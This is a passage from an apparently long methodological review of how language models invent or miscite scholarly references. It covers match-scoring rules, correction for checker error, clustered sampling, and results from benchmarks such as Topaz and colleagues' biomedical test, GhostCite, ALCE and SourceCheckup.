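Naser scored each reference against the closest records in the indexes:

$$\text{score} = 100\,(0.6\,t + 0.2\,a + 0.2\,y)$$

Here *t* is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both, *a* is the overlap between the author lists, and *y* measures whether the years agree. Naser called a score of 80 or more a confirmed match and a score from 65 to 79 a probable one, but counted everything below 80 as invented in the main results.

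Suppose the napping paper from earlier is real, and a model gives the right title and year but only one of the three authors. If *a* is the share of surnames that match, the reference scores 60 + 6.7 + 20 = 86.7. Now suppose the paper doesn't exist, but the same three authors published "Afternoon napping and face recall in older adults" in 2016. The model's title has "word" where the real one has "face", so the titles share seven of nine distinct words. The score is again 46.7 + 20 + 20 = 86.7. Naser's rule would confirm both references, though only the first is to a real paper. If the model also got the year wrong in the first case, the score would fall to 66.7 and the rule would count a real paper as invented.

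Xu and colleagues compared only titles, letter by letter, and required a similarity above 0.9. Only 0.4% of references to real papers scored 0.9 or lower. But the "word" and "face" titles have a similarity of about 0.92, so this rule would accept the invented paper. Topaz and colleagues used a similar threshold and then checked every candidate match by hand, which should catch such a case.

Matching also has to allow for different versions of a paper. Of the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 134 had both a preprint and a published version, and the two may differ in year and venue. A checker that has a record of only one version could mark a correct reference to the other as wrong.

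### Reviewing doubtful matches

A middle band of scores can mean different things in different tests. Zhao, Tang and Qian used almost the same formula as Naser, with a small weight for the venue, and classed scores from 0.60 to 0.85 as unresolved. When they checked 35 of these references by hand, 4 were real, 16 were fabricated and 15 remained unclear. In Naser's middle band, 71 of 75 sampled references were real. One likely reason is that Zhao, Tang and Qian used a more lenient measure of title similarity, so more invented titles scored high enough to reach the middle band, while Naser's stricter measure lowered more real titles into it. The supplied list of real papers may also have contributed.

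Reviewers therefore need to check a sample from every band, with written rules for the difficult cases. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes references in published articles that had the right authors, journal, volume and pages but a very different title. The investigators excluded these after some of the researchers involved traced them to other causes, such as faults in reference-management software, but counted a reference as nonexistent if only the author names were real. Two specialists scored all 300 of Seifi and Seyfi's references without knowing which model had written each one, and they agreed on 286.

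Naser relied on another language model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, to check 75 references from each band. Weighting the results by the size of each band gives a very different overall rate:

| Match score | References | Real in the sample | Estimated number invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40,529 | 75 of 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 of 75 | About 900 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 | About 10,800 |

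On this estimate, about 17% of all the references were invented, not 41.7%. The published rates are probably much too high, although Naser calls them "conservative". Most of the difference comes from the middle band, which was counted as invented in the main results even though almost all of it was real. The 8 real papers among the 75 lowest-scoring references also suggest a lower rate. A sample of 75 could miss a few invented references in the top band, but even if 4% of that band were invented, the total would rise only to about 19%.

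References picked from the supplied list have the opposite effect, because they add real papers that the model didn't have to remember. If about 45,000 references came from memory, including all the invented ones, then roughly a quarter of the 45,000 were invented.

The cut-off affects comparisons between models as well:

| Model | References | Invented if below 80 | Invented if below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
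| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

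About 34% of Claude Haiku 4.5's references fall in the middle band, compared with 2% of GPT-5-mini's. Lowering the cut-off to 65 shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to less than 14. Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last.

### Correcting a rate for the checker's errors

Suppose a test produces 1,000 references, of which 200 are invented and 800 are real. The checker flags 95% of the invented references and 10% of the real ones. It flags 190 + 80 = 270 references, so the apparent rate of invention is 27% when the true rate is 20%.

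If the tester knows how often the checker makes each kind of error, it is possible to work backwards. The share of invented references that the checker flags is its *sensitivity*, Se, and the share of real references that it passes is its *specificity*, Sp. If *p* is the apparent rate and θ the true one, then:

$$p = \mathrm{Se}\,\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

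In the example, the corrected rate is (0.27 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which dates from 1978, to language models that grade answers. They also show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The checker in the example overstates the rate when fewer than two-thirds of the references are invented and understates it when more are. At a true rate of 2%, it would flag 11.7% of references, and most of those flags would be false alarms.

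To estimate the two error rates, the tester needs references already known to be real or invented. Using a sample of these adds uncertainty. With 100 known invented references and 100 known real ones, the formula that Lee and colleagues give puts the corrected rate at 20%, plus or minus about 6.5 points. The uncorrected rate of 27% has a margin of less than 3 points, but it is biased. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the sample of real references, so checking more of those would reduce the margin most.

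Correction may not rescue the results of a poor checker because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, a one-point error in the apparent rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. The correction can also mislead if the checker's error rates differ between models. They probably did in Naser's test, since some models had far more references in the middle band than others.

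A ready-made checker may not be accurate. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), many have no shared evaluation, and the AI conference ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms from the checker it used in 2026.

### Many references from few prompts

A model that knows little about a topic may invent most of its references on that topic. Ten references from one prompt are therefore weaker evidence about the model in general than ten references from ten different prompts.

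Seifi and Seyfi asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics. Grok-4 invented 50 of its 100 references, with nine out of ten invented on two topics and none on another. If the references were independent, the standard error would be 5 points. The spread between topics implies a standard error of about 10 points, the same as for 23 independent references. GPT-5.3 invented 27 of its 100. In a test that ignored the grouping by topic, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance would be about 0.001. Seifi and Seyfi accounted for the grouping and got 0.069, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

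The effect can be even larger when a test uses the same material many times. Topaz and colleagues had 24,518 responses but only 69 passages. If the responses were independent, their overall fabrication rate of 55.4% would have a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. They report an interval of 50.2% to 60.5%, about as wide as 360 independent responses would give.

They calculated the interval with a *bootstrap*. A program draws 69 passages at random from the original 69, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each passage drawn. It then recalculates the rate. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this method with the correction for checker errors by also redrawing the sensitivity and specificity in each round.

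Naser used a bootstrap too, but the interval for GPT-5-mini, 10.4% to 12.5%, is almost exactly what 3,555 independent references would give. The bootstrap probably resampled individual references without grouping them by prompt. The true intervals are likely wider, and small differences, such as 48.3% for Mistral Small 3 versus 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5, probably mean nothing. For the same reason, a tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more by adding topics than by asking for longer lists.

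### Stating the denominator

The same results can produce very different percentages, depending on whether the test counts references or answers. Suppose a model answers 60 prompts with five references each, and 60 of the 300 references are invented. The rate per reference is 20%. If each answer contains one invented reference, 100% of the answers contain a fabrication. If the invented references are all in 12 answers, 20% of the answers contain one.

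Naser's rates are per reference, so an answer with no references doesn't affect them. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference at a time and counted every usable response, including those in which the model declined. A tester can make either kind of rate clear by publishing the number of prompts sent, answers received, requests declined, answers the program couldn't read, references extracted and references in each category.

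## How often references are invented or wrong, and what changes the rate

In the latest large test of models without search, Topaz and colleagues ran 26 models from eight developers in April and July 2026 and classified 24,518 responses. The models invented the reference in 55.4% of responses and got every checked detail right in 14.9%. The five models first released in 2026 did better, inventing the reference in 35.3% of responses and getting every checked detail right in 31.8%.

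The team removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages, and the model had to supply its title, authors, journal and year, with a PubMed number or a DOI. The responses fell into four categories:

| Category | What the model supplied | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title of a real paper, with at least one identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title of a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
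| Fabricated | A title that the team could not find in any of four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

The models named a real paper about 43% of the time. Slightly fewer than half of those references also had the right journal, year and authors.

The scoring ignored relevance, so a real paper on an unrelated topic would not have counted as an error. But the passages were hard. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the team removed was itself a published fabrication, and in some cases there may be no real source for the sentence. The other 19 passages had carried real references and served as controls. Adjusting each model's results to the intended mix of passages changed little, but the team did not report separate rates for the two groups. The rate for ordinary passages could be lower.

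When the models invented a reference, they rarely repeated a fabrication that had appeared in print. The invented titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to those of the published fabrications, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

### Real papers with invented co-authors

Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Typically the model got the first author right and invented the others. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness in Niimi's test.

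Because of these errors, two models that cite real papers equally often can differ greatly in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a verifiable reference in 77.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, so a test that checked only titles and identifiers would have rated them about equally. But Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of all responses from Opus 4.6 were correct in every field, the highest share of any model, compared with 19.9% from Sonnet 4.5.

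Some of that gap may come from how many names each model wrote. The scoring rule accepted shortened lists, so "Hartwell J, et al." would pass if Hartwell was the first author, but a model that wrote out eight names had to get all eight right, in order. A model that abbreviates will therefore look more accurate than one that lists every name, even if both are equally good at recalling authors. Topaz and colleagues do not report how long the lists were.

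The share of author lists a model gets right also depends on which papers it can identify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 61.9% of its author lists right, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But only 5.4% of its responses were verifiable, and the papers it identified were probably famous ones whose author lists had appeared many times in its training text.

Partial matches had more errors in the other fields. Only 67.7% had the right journal, and 65.0% had the right year. When a model can't produce a working identifier, it has probably recalled less of the whole reference.

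### What declining does to a rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 39 of 382 responses (10.2%). It also declined 199 of the requests (52.1%). Among the 183 requests it answered, the fabrication rate was 21.3%.

The table gives both rates for the four models that invented references least often and for Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other model that declined often. The remaining 24 models each declined less than 3% of the time.

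| Model | Invented, of all responses | Declined | Invented, of answered requests | Verifiable, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% | 34.3% |

Counting only answered requests moves Opus 4.8 from first place to fourth. Both rates are valid. The rate for all responses estimates how often a request will produce an invented reference, and the rate for answered requests estimates how often a reference the model supplies will be invented.

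If a model declined only when it would otherwise have invented a reference, the share of its responses with verifiable references would stay the same. The comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests that Opus 4.8 declined much less selectively. Its share of responses with invented references was 8.3 percentage points lower, but its share with verifiable references was also 42.8 points lower. If the two models have memorized the same literature, Opus 4.8 omitted about five verifiable references for each invention it avoided. That is a big assumption, since Anthropic trained them differently, and the interval around the 10.2% is wide (6.3% to 14.4%).

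Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern for general facts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says the company trains its models to decline when they are not confident and to avoid inventing facts or sources. It compares six Claude models on four sets of factual questions without search. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on all four, mainly because it declined more often, not because it knew more. Anthropic counts fabricated citations as factual errors but gives no separate rate for them.

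### Model and size

For every developer that supplied models of different sizes, Topaz and colleagues found that the smallest had the lowest share of verifiable references. The share was 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across Alibaba's three Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters to 12.9% with 235 billion. Mistral's Ministral 3B, with 3 billion parameters, invented 98.4% of its references and produced no verifiable ones. A larger model has more weights in which to store details it has seen only a few times, so this pattern is roughly what one would expect.

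Model size doesn't fully explain how often references are invented. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b invented 78.6% of its references, more than Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sound smaller but whose sizes are not public. Whether a developer had released the model's weights didn't matter much either. DeepSeek-R1 is open and invented 33.6%, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 closed models. Each developer's choice of training text could easily matter as much as size, but comparing finished models can't separate the two effects.

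Xu and colleagues found a similar spread in their GhostCite benchmark, which covers 40 fields of computer science. Without search, rates ranged from 14.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95.3% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Combining the results with and without search gives almost the same range, 14.2% to 94.9%. A manual check of 400 references that the program had marked as invalid confirmed that 392 were invalid.

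Asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference to the rate in that benchmark.

### Familiar topics and narrow ones

The topic of a request can matter as much as the model. Linardon (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied the topic while using only GPT-4o. In June 2025 the team asked it for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered three mental disorders, chosen because they differ in how well the public and researchers know them. Depression is the best known, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance). For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments.

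GPT-4o wrote 176 references and invented 35 of them, or 19.9%:

| Disorder | Invented in overview | Invented in digital treatment review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The difference between disorders was statistically significant (P = 0.001), but that calculation treats the references as independent, and they came from only six reviews. The evidence is weaker if each review counts as one observation. The two depression reviews had the lowest rates of the six, which would happen by chance one time in 15. Still, the result fits the link between citations and recall in Niimi's test.

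The effect of a narrower question is less clear. When the prompt asked about digital treatments, the rate was higher for two of the disorders and lower for the third, and the overall difference could easily be chance (P = 0.21). A narrow question probably raises the rate when the model can recall too few papers on the topic. Linardon notes that more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Every prompt required at least 20 citations, but GPT-4o gave only 17 for body dysmorphic disorder, which may have reduced the number it invented.

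Familiarity also affected the accuracy of citations to real papers. Of the 141 real references, 77 had no errors. The error-free share was 64% for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract gives 59% for the last of these, but the counts in the article are 10 out of 34.) Errors in DOIs were the most common. GPT-4o also attached DOIs to 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

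Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, chose well-known topics. They took 25 clinical guidelines on ear, nose and throat medicine, each with at least 100 citations, and asked three set-ups of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on the same subjects. They repeated every request on three consecutive days and checked 1,947 references. Depending on the session, 1% to 22% of ChatGPT's references and 0% to 26% of Gemini's were wholly false. At most 57% of ChatGPT's references and 42% of Gemini's were accurate in any session, so errors in the details of real papers were common even on well-known topics.

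The team also tested whether topics with more citations had fewer errors, and found a significant link only for the oldest version of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence against an effect of fame, because every topic was already fairly well known and the citation counts were for the 25 guidelines, while the errors could be in any paper the chatbots listed.

Answers also changed from day to day. ChatGPT correctly cited the guideline behind the question on all three days for only 8% to 20% of topics, depending on the version, and Gemini for 4% to 16%. Trying a prompt once therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same product will answer it the next day.

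### Fields and publication dates

Average rates of invented references in the GhostCite benchmark ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries. Individual models varied even more by field. DeepSeek-V3.1 invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in the category "other computer science". Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 21.8% across all fields but reached 97.2% in digital libraries.

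Some of these differences may come from the prompts, which each asked for references related to a "representative paper" in the field. In computer graphics, the real paper that models cited most often was a very well-known one on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and the average rate of invention was 32.5%. In networking, the most cited real paper was about a routing method for satellite networks, and the rate was 73.4%. It would be odd for 13 models to cite such a specialised paper independently, so it was probably the example in the prompt. If so, the models had to find papers related to a very narrow topic, and the high rate is weak evidence about networking as a whole. Xu and colleagues also traced one result directly to the prompt. Grok-4-Fast invented all its references in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining pieces of the example papers.

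The rate of invented references may vary less between broad disciplines than between narrow topics. Linardon cites a test by Mugaanyi and co-workers in which GPT-3.5 invented 27.3% of its references in the natural sciences and 23.4% in the humanities. The gap was larger for DOIs, of which 61.8% were wrong in the natural sciences and 89.4% in the humanities.

References with more recent publication dates are more likely to be invented. In the GhostCite results, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invented, rising to 98.8% of those dated 2025. Some of the rise is inevitable, because a model can't recall a paper published after its training. But the model also makes up the date of an invented reference. If models tend to choose recent years, the rate will rise with the year even if asking for recent work doesn't lead to more invention. Zhao, Tang and Qian avoided this problem by setting the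 date range in the request, and GPT-4o still did much worse when asked for recent work.

### The effect of search

Search generally helps, but many references are still inaccurate. In the ear, nose and throat test, with search on, 51% of references from ChatGPT-4.1 and 41% from Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate. All four set-ups without search did worse. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. That measure includes many errors besides invented references.

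GhostCite is the exception, because switching on search and step-by-step reasoning changed the rate by about one percentage point or less for nine of the 13 models, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues reached the models through a third-party service and caution that the service's switches may not have turned on the developers' full search tools. So for most of the models, the "search on" figures probably still describe citations from memory.

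### Why tests of the same model disagree

Several models appear in more than one test, and their rates can be far apart:

| Model | Invented in the test by Topaz and colleagues | Invented in another test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% (Naser, four technical and scientific fields) |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 19.9% (Linardon, mental health) |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1% | 17% (Niimi, computer science) |
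| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 14.7% (Xu and colleagues, computer science, search off) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 44.2% (Xu and colleagues, search off) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | 59.7% (Xu and colleagues, search off) |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had lower rates in the other tests, most likely because they could choose which papers to cite, while the biomedical passages left them little choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much better on well-known topics, with at most 26% of its references wholly false in any session of the ear, nose and throat test.

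Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite pattern, partly because it declined 14.9% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, which lowered its rate in their study. Naser's published rate is also probably too high.

DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank in the same order in both tests that include all three, but the gap between the best and the worst is 7 points in the biomedical test and 45 in the computer science test. A ranking may carry over to a new task better than the rates themselves, though three models are too few to prove much.

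A study's definitions also affect which category an error falls into. GPT-4o got 85% of author lists right in Linardon's test and 29.8% in the one by Topaz and colleagues. Linardon's team counted a reference as real only if both its title and its authors closely matched an actual publication. A real title with mostly invented co-authors might therefore have counted as a fabrication, which would remove many of the worst author lists from the calculation. In Linardon's test, the model was also free to cite well-known papers, and it may have used search, since Linardon's team didn't report whether ChatGPT's search feature was off.

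The share of fully correct references avoids some of these problems, because a reference with an invented co-author fails under either definition. For GPT-4o, this share still varies widely. It was 44% in the mental health reviews but at most about 14% in the biomedical test, based on multiplying the share of verifiable references by author accuracy. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), 46 of the 196 references (23%) that GPT-4o produced for eight research projects were perfect. Anyone who needs a rate for their own use will learn more from a small test on their own kind of question than from an average of published figures.

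### Whether newer models invent fewer references

In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, which Linardon summarises, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations in short literature reviews and GPT-4 invented 18%, which suggested that the problem might soon disappear. Two years later, Linardon's team tested GPT-4o with prompts modelled on that test, and it invented 19.9%. These figures show no improvement on GPT-4, but the topics were different, so they don't establish that progress had stopped.

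The results from Topaz and colleagues make a better comparison because every model faced the same task. These are OpenAI's main models, leaving out the small and open ones:

| Model | Released | Invented | Verifiable | Author lists right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 38.1% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
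| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% | 68.4% |

The rate of invention fell sharply between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, barely changed over the next 19 months, and then fell by more than half with GPT-5.5. Author lists improved during those 19 months. Even at GPT-5.5's rate of 14.5%, a list of ten references would contain at least one invention 79% of the time if each reference's chance of being invented were independent. Inventions tend to cluster on difficult topics, so the real figure is probably lower.

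Anthropic's models don't follow a steady trend either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, invented 13.0%, and the later Opus 4.6 invented 18.5%. Among the company's small models, the rate fell from 53.5% for Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 to 32.7% for Haiku 4.5 in 2025, but the share of verifiable references stayed at about 35%. Haiku 4.5 invented less because it declined more often and more of its references were partial matches.

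Rates for models released in 2026 span a similar range, from 10.2% for Opus 4.8 to 71.4% for Mistral Small. The group's average is 35.3%, but it would be about 24% without Mistral Small, which produced about half of the group's invented references. A recent model can therefore still have a high rate, particularly if it is small.

Topaz and colleagues also point out that newer models' training data extend later, so these models may have seen papers that didn't exist when developers trained the older ones. That may give newer models an advantage that has little to do with better recall. A model that does well on today's literature could do worse on papers published after its training.

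None of these tests includes a model released after May 2026. In the physics study, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 got every detail right in all 40 references that the researchers assessed. But these references all came from a single project, and ChatGPT can search the web, so it may not have written them from memory. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which does search, got every detail right in 108 of 139 references in the same study.

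The best evidence on a later model concerns general facts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics, answered without search. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher because it declined less often. If the same happens with references, a newer model could correctly cite more real papers than its predecessor and also invent more references.

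## Whether a real work supports the claim it is cited for

A model can cite a real paper, get every detail of the reference right and still mislead the reader. The napping reference would mislead readers this way if Hartwell's trial existed but had found no benefit.

Many misattributions are harder to spot. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer in which GPT-4, with search on, recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and need less of it. In another answer, the model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a source with the opposite conclusion.

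*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A trial with 20 participants may fully support a sentence about its own results and still be a poor basis for medical advice.

### Support for a single claim

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) say that a source *P* supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary reader would be willing to say "According to *P*, *s*". They call a sentence that passes this test and comes with its source *attributable to identified sources*, or AIS.

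A sentence must make sense on its own before anyone can test it. In "He was 25 years old", it is unclear who "he" is and when he was 25, so the tester first uses the conversation to expand the sentence to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The date of the test can matter too, as with "George Harrison died over 15 years ago".

A source can support a claim that it doesn't state if a reader can work the claim out from what it says. A paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, because a reader can do the subtraction. Other cases need more background knowledge. A source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the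 trilogy. Careful readers may disagree about how much of this reasoning to allow.

By design, AIS does not assess whether the claim is true or whether the source is reliable. A false sentence passes if it accurately reports an unreliable page.

The framework also assumes that the system supplies a specific part of a document, such as a paragraph. A citation from memory usually names a whole paper, so the tester has to get the paper and look for a passage that might support the sentence.

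### Scoring a whole answer

Most answers contain several claims, and a claim may have several citations. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) score such answers with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to.

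Let *C* be the set of sources cited for a sentence *s*, and let φ equal 1 if a text implies the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The sentence scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support it without *c*:

$$\phi(c,s)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C\setminus\{c\},\,s)=1$$

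A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence scored 1 for recall and the citation isn't irrelevant.

Here is an invented answer of four sentences, with equally imaginary sources:

| Sentence | What the cited works found | Fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short afternoon nap improves word recall in people over 65. | Hartwell: it does. Duarte: naps shorten lorry drivers' reaction times. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
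| Most people over 65 nap every week, and naps under 30 minutes don't disturb their sleep at night. | Brandt: most nap every week. Ito: short naps don't disturb their sleep. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Regular napping prevents dementia. | Ruiz: regular nappers had less dementia, for unknown reasons. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Anyone who can't fall asleep should rest quietly instead. | No citation | No | – |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

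Brandt and Ito both count, even though each supports only half of the sentence, because removing either one would leave part of it unsupported. If each citation had to support a whole sentence alone, only Hartwell would count, and the score would be 20%. Brandt and Ito would both score 0 under the original rule if the second sentence had a third clause that neither source covered, because the sentence would then fail on recall.

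A system can raise its precision by citing less. Without Duarte and Ruiz, precision in the example would be 100% and recall would still be 50%. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the citations in answers by Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.4% for recall and 58.1% for precision. When a much smaller model added its own citations to the same answers, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%.

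If Hartwell's paper were fabricated, recall in the example would drop to 25% and precision to 40%. The scores would be the same if the paper were real but irrelevant, so a test of citations from memory should report fabricated references separately.

### Benchmarks that supply the documents

The two measures come from ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions that Gao and colleagues built. For each question, a search program finds relevant 100-word passages, and the model writes an answer that cites them. A second model then checks whether the cited passages imply each sentence. Its judgments matched those of human judges 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. The precision figure is lower partly because the second model can't detect partial support.

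A high citation score doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A system that copies out the first passage and cites it will score almost perfectly, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Choosing answers by their citation score can also inflate that score. When the team generated four answers to each factual question and kept the one with the best automatic recall score, automatic recall in a sample rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall as judged by humans rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%.

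ALCE includes one condition in which the model had no documents. ChatGPT, in a version from March 2023, saw only the question and wrote its answer from memory. A search program then compared each sentence with 100 passages and attached the closest match. The table compares this with the standard condition, in which ChatGPT had five passages while writing:

| Questions | Recall, with passages | Recall, from memory | Expected content, with passages | Expected content, from memory |
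|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 73.6% | 26.7% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Questions with a list as the answer | 20.5% | 10.0% | 20.8% | 32.9% |
| "How" and "why" questions | 51.1% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

The last two columns show how much of the expected content the answers contained. On two of the three sets, the answers from memory contained more of it, yet their citations were much worse. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT often wrote correct sentences that didn't resemble any of the passages, so the program had trouble finding a match.

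The search program chose these sources, so the citations are not from memory. Still, the result shows that a good answer may be hard to support after it is written. A model that writes a sentence first and then names a paper for it could have similar trouble, although a whole paper has more room for a supporting passage than 100 words do.

### Medical answers with and without search

SourceCheckup, which a team at Stanford built, comes closer to testing citations from memory. According to Stanford HAI, the team asked five models 1,200 medical questions and requested sources. The team used GPT-4 to split the answers into separate statements and check them against the sources, in more than 40,000 comparisons. GPT-4's judgments matched the consensus of physicians more often than individual physicians agreed with each other.

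SourceCheckup is more lenient than ALCE in one way. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even one cited beside a different sentence. In the napping example, the second sentence would become two statements, so three of the five statements would pass. But the whole answer would fail, because every statement has to pass.

When GPT-4 used search, about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For questions based on posts to a Reddit medical forum, only 30% of its answers were fully supported.

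The other four models, which didn't search first, did worse. Gemini Pro fully supported as few as 10% of its answers. These models also invented many of their web addresses, and an address that leads nowhere can't support anything, so that figure doesn't measure how often the models miscited real pages. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the figure. If every answer has ten statements and each statement has an independent 80% chance of being supported, only about 11% of answers will pass.

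The team later extended the test to seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support, depending on the model. All seven models are now several generations old.

### What remains unknown about citations from memory

Most of these benchmarks give the model documents, so their results apply only partly to citations from memory. A model given a passage can misread it or cite the wrong one, whereas a model without search may have learned only a paper's title and have to guess what the paper found. The large audits of invented references didn't test whether the cited works support the claims.

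Abbas and colleagues' experiment with altered passages gives only indirect evidence, because it can't show how often a paper cited from memory would fail to support its sentence. When the four larger models took an answer from the passages, they cited a passage that contained it 85.7% to 99.5% of the time, so they were able to cite correctly. When they answered from memory instead, their citations all failed, but the design guaranteed this because no passage still contained the remembered facts.

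A direct test would start with answers written without search and set aside the fabricated references. Two readers would then read each remaining paper in full and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The misattribution rate should be the share of these real papers that don't support their sentence, because dividing by all references would make a model that invents more papers appear to misattribute less.

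### Support failures with search on

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search-enabled models from five companies in March and April 2026. They downloaded the pages the models cited and used GPT-4o-mini to compare 761,495 citations with the text of those pages.
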